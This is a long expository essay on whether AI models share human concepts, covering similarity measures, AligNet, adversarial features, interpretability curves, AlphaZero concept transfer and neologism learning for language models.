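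One study fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human odd-one-out choices from the THINGS dataset, using a full matrix of learned weights. It then adjusted the models' randomness to match the variability of people's answers. The researchers picked one model, generated artificial choices from it, and fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch. If the method works, the model that produced the choices should predict new ones best.

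With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the comparison identified the model that had produced the data less than 20% of the time. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time. The comparison was still right less than 50% of the time with 100,000 triplets, and less than 80% even with 4.2 million. It repeatedly picked one model, a version of CLIP, for data that other models had produced.

Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions, since models with more units have more weights to fit and might have had an unfair advantage. This didn't improve the results. Models were harder to identify when fitting had changed their similarities a lot. Using a less flexible adapter, or none, made the right model easier to identify but made every model worse at predicting human choices.

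This finding undermines the inference that a model must have had human-like representations before fitting if it predicts people well afterward. It doesn't undermine AligNet's use of the teacher, which only has to predict human choices. Real comparisons are also harder than the simulation because people are not among the 20 candidates, so the top-scoring model is at most the closest one available.

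Stricter similarity measures are better at telling models apart. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, compared 35 vision models to test whether each measure gives higher scores to pairs of models from the same family, meaning those with the same type of architecture and training. They divided the difference between the average within-family and between-family scores by the typical spread of the scores. This gave 3.95 for RSA and 3.91 for CKA, so both separated the families clearly. A flexible linear fit from one model to another separated them less well.

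Wu and colleagues also tested soft matching, which pairs individual units in one network with units in another, and it scored 3.59. Unlike RSA and CKA, it is sensitive to rotation, because a rotated unit may no longer have a good match. We can therefore learn a lot from similarity measures about how a model was produced. But a measure that separates families of models can still miss a difference within a family, as RSA and CKA did with the regrouped digit networks.

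### What a perfect match does guarantee

A stricter definition of similarity avoids the problem of faint signals. Under the definition that Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, propose, two representations *Z*₁ and *Z*₂ of an input *X* are similar only if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks:

$$I(X; Z_2 \mid Z_1) = I(X; Z_1 \mid Z_2) = 0$$

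(*X* now denotes the input instead of the table of activity.) The representations then support the same answers to any question whose answer the input determines. Suppose a small network *h* uses *Z*₂ to predict whether a diamond is genuine. If a map *s* turns *Z*₁ into *Z*₂ without loss, then *h*(*s*(*Z*₁)) gives the same answer from *Z*₁. The proof also works if *s* and *h* must be simple, such as linear, as long as applying one after the other still counts as simple.

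This rules out the example with the glass copy, because a network that leaves out the second number can't rebuild it, however alike the two similarity matrices look. But the guarantee requires a perfect match. In practice, Almudévar and Ortega score a map by the share of the variation in *Z*₂ that it reproduces from *Z*₁. In the example, the first number accounts for 1 unit of variation and the second for 0.01. A network that has only the first number therefore scores 1/1.01, or about 0.99, even though it can't tell a diamond from glass.

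Experiments on 58 image classifiers, with over 12,000 comparisons between layers, fit the theory. As the score for two layers approached 1, it became almost certain that one could replace the other through a fitted map and keep more than 95% of the accuracy. But layers with low scores could often replace each other too. RSA and CKA tracked the stricter score closely in simple networks, but Almudévar and Ortega treat them only as proxies. The experiments didn't include transformers, the architecture behind language models.

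The stricter definition therefore resolves the worry that Lampinen and colleagues raise, at least when the match is perfect. It doesn't address the other findings, because it concerns what someone could read out of a layer, not what information the network uses or how. For example, if a layer represented both the rough size of a sum and its last digit, someone could read the sum from that layer whichever method the network used to add.

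The definition is also hard to apply to people. Odd-one-out data record people's choices, not the full representation that a map would need to rebuild. Researchers could use brain recordings instead, but these capture only part of what a person represents.

### Comparing computations directly

Researchers can find out how a network computes something by intervening on its parts. If silencing a group of units changes the answer, the answer depends on them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use interventions to test whether two networks follow the same procedure, even if nobody can say what that procedure is.

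They begin by changing parts of network A that don't affect its answers on a task. This produces a variant with different activity but, they assume, the same procedure. They then check whether A's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of network B. They repeat this with many variants of both networks and with the roles of A and B swapped. If *p* is the share of checks in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score is

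$$\text{congruity} = 1 - |2p - 1|$$

If A and B follow the same procedure, B should look like another variant of A, so *p* is about one half and the score is close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, *p* is 1 and the score is 0.

To create a test with known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. The team built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same procedure had high scores. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting network and one counting network averaged 0.01.

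The method also worked fairly well on existing language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models share one circuit for this task, while the Pythia family of models shares another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the Pythia models scored unexpectedly high when compared with a GPT-2 model.

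This is the most direct reply to Bertram and colleagues, and to the cases of the skull and the sum. We can learn little about computation from a single similarity score, but the score becomes informative when we know how much it varies among networks that share a procedure. However, researchers must first find out which parts of a network the task doesn't use, which is hard for complicated tasks. They also can't compare a model with a person this way, because they can't make variants of someone's brain.

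The method could, however, compare a model before and after human-aligned training. Such training may change much more than the similarities it targets. AligNet's students also got better at most image tasks, which would be surprising if they had only learned to rearrange their output. The network trained to copy the skull shows that imitation can leave a network disorganised, but it started from random weights, so it doesn't show what further training does to a capable model.

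No published result seems to show how deeply AligNet changes a model's internal computation. AligNet penalises large changes, but small changes to many weights can have large effects. Mahner and colleagues' results for the retrained models come from similarity matrices, so they can't show whether the circuits changed.

### Which benefits need which kind of alignment

A model is behaviourally aligned with people if it gives the answers they give, representationally aligned if it treats the same things as similar, and computationally aligned if it reaches its answers by the same steps. Behavioural alignment doesn't guarantee the other two, as the skull and sum examples show. High representational alignment doesn't guarantee the same behaviour either, because a later layer can amplify a difference that hardly affects the similarity score.

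Learning values from few judgments needs representational alignment, and the findings above threaten this benefit least. The kernel regression that Wynn and colleagues studied uses only the similarity matrix, so rotating the representation doesn't change its predictions. Faint signals also have little effect on it. Given a value of 1 for the diamond, such a learner estimates the glass copy's value at 0.99/1.01, or 0.98. It relies on the same matrix in which the two look alike to a researcher, so it values them almost equally. The main risk is that agreement on tested acts may not extend to new ones. A network that learns by adjusting all its weights could also pick up the faint signal, so the matrix is a less reliable guide to what it will learn.

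Even if a model has learned people's values, its actions might not depend on them. Checking this requires looking at the computation.

Researchers can find a human concept inside a machine only if the concept is recoverable from the representation. This requirement is closer to Almudévar and Ortega's definition than to a high alignment score, because the difference between a diamond and a convincing fake may be one of the faint signals that such a score can miss. A human-like layout might make common concepts easier to find without helping researchers detect that difference. If someone builds a reporter to answer questions from the representation, researchers would have to examine the reporter's computation to tell whether it tracks the facts or predicts what people would conclude.

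Making features easier to interpret requires both representational alignment and a way to find the right directions. Explaining how a model reaches an answer is harder, because someone has to trace how the features work together. The steps don't have to be the ones a human would use, as long as a person can follow them and test the explanation by changing the features and predicting the new answer.

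## Whether human concepts limit what a model can do

A model that has to use concepts people can follow might perform worse than one that can use any concept. Critics who make this objection often combine three claims: that human concepts lack distinctions some tasks need, that training a model towards human concepts destroys distinctions it already has, and that any loss of performance would lead developers to drop the constraint. Some of these claims could be true without the others. A model could keep distinctions that people lack while its broad categories become more human-like, and developers might accept slightly worse performance in return for a model they can check.

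### Missing, weakened and erased distinctions

Human concepts lack distinctions that some tasks need. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Given photographs from one man and one woman, it could tell which was which 97% of the time, although eye doctors knew of no sign that would let them do this. A representation limited to the signs doctors look for would probably fail at this. Concept bottleneck models lose accuracy when identifying birds for a similar reason, since a list of named features rarely captures everything that separates 200 species.

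A model can have human-like broad categories without being limited to them. Lampinen and Greff give the example of a system that can identify hundreds of makes and models of car but misses what cars have in common with aeroplanes. The system could learn that similarity and still distinguish the makes and models.

Whether a model forgets distinctions it learned before alignment depends on how much the training shrinks them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model represents each picture by one number for kind (animal or plant) and one for colour (green or brown). Before alignment, the numbers are ±0.5 for kind and ±1 for colour. Afterwards, they are ±1 for kind and ±0.4 for colour. A classifier has seen two labelled pictures, a brown dog and a green lettuce, and gives each new picture the label of the nearer one. It is then given a picture of a green lizard.

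| | Distance to brown dog | Distance to green lettuce | "Animal or plant?" | "Green or brown?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 2 | 1 | Plant (wrong) | Green (right) |
| After alignment | 0.8 | 2 | Animal (right) | Brown (wrong) |

The same change helps the classifier with one question and hurts it with the other. With many labelled pictures, the classifier could learn to give colour more weight and answer both questions correctly. But if alignment had reduced the colour values to 0, more labels would not restore them. So a lower score on tests with few examples may mean only that a distinction has become harder to use, and researchers need tests with many labelled examples to find out whether it is gone.

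### How AligNet's students performed

The strongest evidence that human-like concepts don't reduce what a model can do comes from AligNet. Muttenthaler and colleagues froze the retrained student models, trained simple linear classifiers on their representations, and compared the results with those for the original models.

| Test | What the model has to do | Result after alignment |
|---|---|---|
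| One-shot classification, ten datasets | Learn each class from one labelled picture | Better in 32 of 40 comparisons (DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on pet breeds) |
| BREEDS, four datasets | Recognise a broad class from members it wasn't trained on, such as poodles after dalmatians | Better for every model on all four |
| ImageNet-A | Classify photographs that models tend to get wrong | Better for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points |

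CapPa, a model that learned by writing captions, became 1.6 times as accurate on ImageNet-A. If it is also the model that gained 9.5 points, its accuracy rose from about 16% to about 25%, so it still misclassified about three quarters of the pictures.

The gains were smaller on other variants of ImageNet. According to the paper's supplement, accuracy rose by an average of 1.8 points on corrupted pictures and 1.4 points on drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The SigLIP models got slightly worse on both. SigLIP2, a stronger successor, barely changed or got worse on this group of tests, though it usually still improved on one-shot learning and BREEDS.

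The supplement also claims that the aligned models are about as robust as models trained specifically for robustness, but the comparison scores come from another group's survey. On corrupted pictures, the aligned classifier scores 72.3% and the survey's ordinary classifier 34.3%. The team's own comparison of models before and after alignment found an average gain of only 1.8 points, so most of that gap probably comes from differences in how the two groups trained or tested their models.

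Much of the gain also comes from copying a strong teacher rather than from human judgments. When Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had not been trained on human judgments, its students achieved most of the improvement in one-shot learning. The human-aligned teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. In these tests, human alignment therefore usually did no harm and helped a little.

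Another reason for caution is that people chose the categories in nearly all these tests. If alignment had destroyed a distinction that nobody has a name for, a test of whether a model can recognise pets or flowers wouldn't reveal it.

In another of the team's experiments, similarity judgments were nearly enough to teach a network broad categories, but finer recognition needed other training as well. The team trained a network with random starting weights on AligNet's triplets alone. On two of the BREEDS datasets, it did as well as models with ordinary pretraining. But when it had to learn ImageNet's 1,000 classes from one picture per class, it was right only about 27% of the time, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

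### Where alignment has cost accuracy

Aligning models with people less carefully has made them worse at other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) contrasts naive linear transformations, which cause this loss, with gLocal, an earlier linear method from Muttenthaler's group. gLocal changes the large-scale layout of a model's representations but penalises changes to which items are close neighbours, and it kept or slightly improved performance. The AligNet supplement reports that a version without this penalty agreed slightly better with people but did worse on other tasks.

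The supplement also contains a clear example of a weakened distinction. The team applied the small adapter, which had turned SigLIP into the teacher, directly to other models. This is what happened to ViT-S, the smallest supervised classifier, as measured by agreement with human odd-one-out choices:

| Version of ViT-S | THINGS | Small differences within a category | Two pictures from one category, one from another |
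|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.3% | 51.3% | 92.2% |
| With adapter only | 50.0% | 43.4% | 85.3% |
| Full AligNet training | 59.4% | 58.9% | 93.8% |

The adapter improved agreement on THINGS, whose triplets mostly compare very different objects, but made ViT-S worse at telling which two pictures belonged to the same category. Full training removed this decline. For CapPa, the adapter raised the score on the same test from 70.4% to 87.9%.

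Fine-tuning two whole models directly on the THINGS choices lowered their accuracy at learning ImageNet from one picture per class under almost all training settings. The fine-tuned models also predicted held-out human choices less well than AligNet's students did. Since more human-like models performed better, the damage came from overfitting to a small set of pictures, not from becoming too human-like.

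The effect also depends on the kind of human judgment used in training. Sundaram and colleagues, in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (2024), fine-tuned models on people's judgments of which of two variations looked more like a reference picture. The models got better at counting objects, finding other pictures of the same object and marking out objects in a scene, but worse at some standard classification tasks. One plausible reason is that such judgments depend on pose, colour and layout, which help with counting but not with identifying a dog's breed.

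*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) trained a vision transformer to attend to the parts of a picture that people attend to, and its accuracy stayed the same on ImageNet, on corrupted pictures and on ObjectNet, a test with unfamiliar photographs. The ImageNet evidence was strong, with results 222 times more probable if the training made no difference than under the alternative the researchers tested. But matching where people look may do little to help them understand a model. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* compared six models and found that how much a model relied on the same image regions as people was hardly related to how well people understood its features.

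Comparisons between existing models suggest a trade-off between accuracy and similarity to human perception. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) found that larger models, longer training, stronger regularisation and more heavily altered training pictures usually make vision transformers more accurate but less like people in how they perceive distorted images. However, this doesn't show that aligning a given model would make it less accurate. Of AligNet's three supervised classifiers, the largest made the least human-like choices on THINGS before alignment and the most human-like after. With ten labelled pictures per class, its accuracy also rose the most, by an average of 8.3 points, compared with 2.4 for the smallest.

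A high score for alignment with human similarity judgments doesn't show that a model has kept its finer distinctions. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) trained networks from scratch to sort pictures into only eight broad classes. These networks' similarity judgments matched people's better than those of networks trained on 1,000 classes. One of eight equally common labels carries 3 bits of information, while one of 1,000 carries almost 10, so training with the broad labels did much less to make the networks separate a spaniel from a terrier. Developers who selected models by this score alone could choose ones that had learned less.

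*Position* (2025) argues that when models that combine vision and language fit image representations to text, they lose spatial detail that later reasoning can't restore. In its test with hidden text, models read the text better after the researchers lowered the resolution, which suggests that they relied on a picture's overall content and made poor use of its fine structure. The training target was text rather than similarity judgments, but the mechanism is the same as with the colour values, because a later stage can't use a difference that an earlier stage has erased.

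### Useful patterns that people cannot see

An older line of research examined directly whether models benefit from patterns that people can't see. It began with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that they look the same to a person but fool a network. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these alterations often work by changing patterns that really do predict the label.

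To test this, they took a photograph of, say, a dog, chose another class at random, such as "cat", and altered the pixels until a trained network classified it as "cat". They labelled the altered image "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this for the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a new network on the relabelled images. To a person, most of the labels were wrong. Yet the new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version, every dog got the same wrong label, so learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on real photographs. The network still scored 43.7%. It must have learned from the invisible changes, and those patterns must also occur in real photographs.

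Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed why excluding such patterns can reduce accuracy. Suppose a label *y* is either 1 or −1. One strong feature equals *y* 95% of the time. There are also *d* weak features, each of which is almost pure noise:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is nearly useless for predicting the label. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03*y* and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker can move that average to −0.03*y* by shifting every weak feature by 0.06, which is small compared with each feature's noise. A classifier that uses the average is then almost always wrong. The same shift is too small to reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that withstands the attack must rely on that feature,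 which limits its accuracy to 95%.

Real networks showed the same pattern. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) trained a network to resist small alterations to pictures. It classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network. Tsipras and colleagues found that robust networks were more sensitive to the edges and shapes that people notice, so in this case more human-like features went with lower accuracy.

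Later work made this loss of accuracy look less fundamental. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that pictures of different classes in standard datasets differ by more than an attacker could alter them. A classifier can therefore be both accurate and robust on these datasets, and the loss must come partly from how researchers train. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a robust network that classified about 94% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. It was much larger than earlier networks and learned from many additional synthetic pictures, so the main drawback of robustness had become the computing power it required rather than the accuracy it lost.

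The invisible patterns may also be less useful than they first seemed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the patterns helped networks trained to classify but were largely useless to networks that learned without labels, so they may be shortcuts that suit one kind of training. Similarly, *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that robust networks often did better than ordinary ones after further training on new tasks, despite being less accurate on ImageNet.

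None of these experiments trained a model on human similarity judgments. A model that resists tiny changes to its input has to ignore some features that people can't see, but the features it still uses don't have to follow human categories.

### A curve from confused concepts to alien ones

The evidence so far concerns models that recognise everyday things, which people do very well. The worry that human concepts would limit a model is greater for models that surpass people. A curve attributed to Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher, describes what might happen to those models' concepts. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), described the curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah, but he cautions that the post is his own interpretation of Olah's views.

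The curve relates how easy a model is to interpret to how capable it is. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they cannot express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours. Beyond that point, their concepts become increasingly alien, and the models become harder to interpret again.

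The curve is a sketch based on experience with image classifiers. It has no measured points, and nobody could have measured its far end in 2019. The rise towards human level is also in doubt, since Zimmermann and colleagues found newer vision models no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. A defender could reply that those models still have confused concepts, or that single units are the wrong thing to examine. Either reply may be right, but the curve becomes hard to test if every result showing no improvement is explained by saying the models still have confused concepts. "Human level" also differs between tasks, so one model could be past the peak in arithmetic and short of it in judging scenes.

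Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis holds that nearly all capable minds converge on the same concepts. If that is true, the interpretability curve levels off after human ability, because there are no better alien concepts to find. In a weaker version, the number of useful concepts is limited, but people have learned only some of them. Interpretability would then dip when a model used an unfamiliar concept and recover once people had learned it. If the hypothesis is false, the curve keeps falling.

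A drop in interpretability as models become more capable would only show that human concepts limit performance if the drop came from the models' use of unfamiliar concepts. A model might also become hard to follow because it combines thousands of familiar concepts in one step. Restricting such a model to human concepts would reduce its performance little, but it wouldn't make the model easy to understand.

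### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is a common example of a machine that did better without learning from people. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat a stronger predecessor, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11.

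The match against Master is more informative, because Master used the same kind of network and learning method but started from human games and received some input features that people had designed. The team also trained a network only to predict professional players' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network became the stronger player within a day. Imitating people's moves therefore limited how well the first network played.

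This is evidence about human data more than about human-like representations. Nobody required the networks that learned from human games to represent positions as similar when players do. AlphaGo Zero could still arrive at human concepts without human games. It rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that players study, though it later favoured some variations of its own, and researchers have since found familiar chess concepts in its successor, AlphaZero. A program could also organise positions as people do while learning from self-play which moves win.

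A proper test would train two networks by self-play and penalise one for departing from expert players' judgments of which positions are similar. Human-like similarity would limit how well a network can play if the penalised network stayed weaker however long both trained, but not if it only fell behind at first or learned faster. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

### An unconstrained part beside a human-aligned one

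Designers could try to avoid the cost by giving a model two representations, a human-aligned one *h* and an unconstrained one *u*, and letting the answer depend on both:

$$y = f(h, u)$$

If *u* is large enough, the model can use any distinction it would have used otherwise, so it keeps its capability. But nobody can explain what *u* contributes, which is also a problem with the side channels that Havasi and colleagues added to concept bottlenecks.

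One could limit the damage by also computing an answer from *h* alone and having a person review the cases where the two answers differ. If *h* alone is right 90% of the time and the full model 95%, the answers must differ in at least 5% of cases, including every case in which *u* corrects a mistake. Always siding with *h* would reduce accuracy to 90%, while always trusting the full model would mean relying on a part the person can't explain. To do better, they would have to judge the cases themselves, which may be impossible if *u* detects patterns that people can't see, such as those in the photographs of the eye.

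The design is still useful because it shows how often the unexplained part changes the answer. A hospital might accept the design for sorting scans but not for deciding treatment. But even when the two answers agree, the full model may not have reached its answer through *h*, since *u* may contain the same information.

Developers deciding whether to keep any such constraint would weigh the performance they lose against the benefit of being able to check the model. AligNet gives them little reason to avoid human alignment for everyday pictures. It also gives those who care only about accuracy little reason to collect human judgments, because a teacher model that doesn't use them provides most of the benefit. If the curve attributed to Olah is right, the constraint would reduce performance more as models passed human ability, so developers would be most tempted to drop it from the models that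 people most need to check. If Wentworth is right, that temptation might never arise for most concepts.

### Where a cap is likely

Human concepts are unlikely to limit a model much on tasks where people define the right answer, such as judging whether a photograph shows an animal or a letter sounds rude. Broad human categories can even help on these tasks, especially when there are few training examples or the test cases differ from the training cases.

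Human concepts are more likely to limit a model when the right answer comes from an instrument or a measured outcome and people have never had to notice the signs that predict it. Medical images are one example, and predicting the properties of a molecule may be another. Text length is a trivial case, because people ignore it when they compare two acts. When the reward was text length, Wynn and colleagues' human similarity matrix did worse during learning than one built from lengths. Human concepts may also limit fine visual discrimination if the judgments come from people without the relevant training, because a birdwatcher can tell apart species that most participants in a similarity study would treat as the same.

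The risk that human concepts will limit a model is probably greatest in mathematics, fundamental physics and games with clear winners. In these fields, a model can often check its results by proof, experiment or play, so it can keep improving by using concepts that no person has thought of yet.

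## Teaching people the machine's concepts instead

Researchers could also leave the model's concepts as they are and extend human vocabulary so that people can understand them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue for this approach in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They picture human and machine concepts as partly overlapping. Researchers who look inside a model for concepts such as truth or sentiment are searching the overlap, and Hewitt and colleagues want them to search the concepts that only machines have as well. Their example is a move that surprised top players, AlphaGo's 37th in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. They suspect the move reflected a general pattern that people still don't understand.

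### Whether the gap will widen

Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen once models surpass human ability, as in the curve attributed to Olah, because a machine that does things no person can do must rely on knowledge people lack. Language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to good code and poetry, but that progress was toward human ability, so they don't take it as a sign that the overlap will keep growing. They add that some gaps show no sign of closing. For instance, nobody can explain why one meaningless word in a prompt sometimes changes a model's answer completely.

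However, better performance doesn't always come from new concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, list three possible sources of superhuman ability: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A machine whose only advantage was computing power could win every game using familiar concepts. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the part of *M* outside *H* may also stay small. The overlap is certainly large in chess. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the activity of AlphaZero's network, although the program was trained without human games.

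Hewitt and colleagues warn that even where human and machine concepts overlap, a familiar label can lead people to assume that the machine's concept is the one they know. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment. Calling it "sentiment-M" wouldn't reveal how it differs from the human concept, but it would remind researchers that it probably does, in ways they haven't found yet. The "black wings" unit, for example, also carried information about species.

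People could also describe a machine's concept in existing words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may always be possible, but the description could be very long. For example, someone who had to define a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to talk about houseboats.

### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt and colleagues' method is called neologism learning, after the term for a newly coined word. A language model starts by turning each word, or piece of a word, into a vector called its embedding. The method has three steps:

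1. Add an embedding for a word the model has never seen, starting from random numbers or a copy of an existing word's embedding.
2. Write requests that contain the new word. Pair each with a chosen response that fits the intended meaning and a rejected one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the chosen responses, and keep all the model's other weights fixed.

Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, give the loss that this training minimises. Let Δ_c be how far training has raised the natural logarithm of the chosen response's probability, and Δ_r the same for the rejected response. Then

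$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big) - \log \sigma(\beta \Delta_c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

With β = 0.2, the loss starts at 1.39. Raising Δ_c to 5 reduces it to 0.63. Lowering Δ_r to −5 instead reduces it only to 1.01, because the second term doesn't change. The model therefore can't do well just by avoiding the rejected responses.

After training, people can use the word in ordinary sentences. If they leave it out, the model behaves exactly as it did before. But because the rest of the model is frozen, the word can only elicit distinctions the model could already make.

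Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, an open Google model. In the first test, they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words, and none of Gemma's answers to the test questions met the limits. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length, many more answers met them.

The second word stood for variety. They trained it to favour a fresh answer over a repeat of the previous one, then had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would have a 69% chance of finding the right number within 10 guesses and over 99% within 40. Without the new word, Gemma's chance was only about 20% even after 100 guesses, because it nearly always said 5 or 7. Using the word raised that chance greatly.

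Unlike the first two words, which taught the model human concepts, the third was meant to teach people one of the model's concepts. Gemma scored its own answers, and the team trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to answers requested as "extremely good" in this sense and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good". The "extremely good" answers were effusive, while a request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal. People can learn something about Gemma's standards from this, but the team could have learned it by reading Gemma's lowest-scoring answers, many of which were refusals.

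### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a newer Gemma model. They trained a new word for each of seven simple concepts, such as short, flattering and wrong answers. They then measured how far each word moved the model from its usual answers toward the training examples. For instance, Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words and the short examples averaged 90, so answers averaging 439 words would close half the gap. The new words closed 92% of the gap on average, though the one for long answers closed only 36%.

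The team then asked Gemma to explain the new words. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether the answers changed in the same way. Long descriptions, which a stronger model summarised from Gemma's replies, closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 39% for the best single-word synonym for each concept.

One synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". Few people would guess what a "lack answer" is, but asking for one cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, where the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The team calls such words machine-only synonyms. They support the warning about labels, since the ordinary meaning of "lack" doesn't explain its effect on either model.

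An explanation can pass this check without describing the right concept. The description of the "wrong answer" word was an instruction to give a random word or string of characters, and it closed 127% of the gap. Gibberish fails to answer a question, but it isn't what people usually mean by a wrong answer.

The new words were most useful for a concept with no English name: answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better than the new word.

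Where a plain description exists, it may work just as well as a new word. Park and colleagues trained new words on another model, Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the original English instruction closed 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the instruction did better (85.7% against 69.2%). Using both new words in one request reduced the new word's figure for child-suited answers to 23.4%, which counts against the claim that new words combine like ordinary ones. Hewitt and colleagues trained their words together, which may help them combine. Africa and Holmes (2026) put the method to a different use in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. They tie unwanted behaviour to a new word during training and then remove the word so that users can't type it.

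None of these experiments tested whether a person had learned a machine's concept. The strongest evidence on that comes from chess.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues, whose work first appeared as a preprint in 2023, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations of the game. The team assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction *v* in one layer's activity, and that when the search prefers one line of play to another, some concept often explains why. Let *z*ₜ⁺ be the layer's activity after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity after *t* moves of a worse one. The team looked for

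$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t$$

The concept must therefore be at least as present throughout the better line as in the worse one. A usable version must also exclude the vector of zeros, which always meets this condition. Minimising the sum of the absolute values in *v* keeps most of them at zero, which removes irrelevant information. The team added worse lines that branch off at later moves so that fewer directions would fit by chance. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

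To find new concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They also compared how many independent directions were needed to represent positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's positions required more directions in two late layers (8,269 versus 7,857 in one and 6,771 versus 6,544 in the other), so the researchers searched those layers.

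The candidates then had to pass two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. For each concept, the team found positions that illustrated it and chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. Students learned faster from these positions than from random ones from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

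The second filter tested novelty. The team rebuilt each remaining vector from the main directions in human games, then from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates.

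### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters who have all held a world championship title. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

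| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

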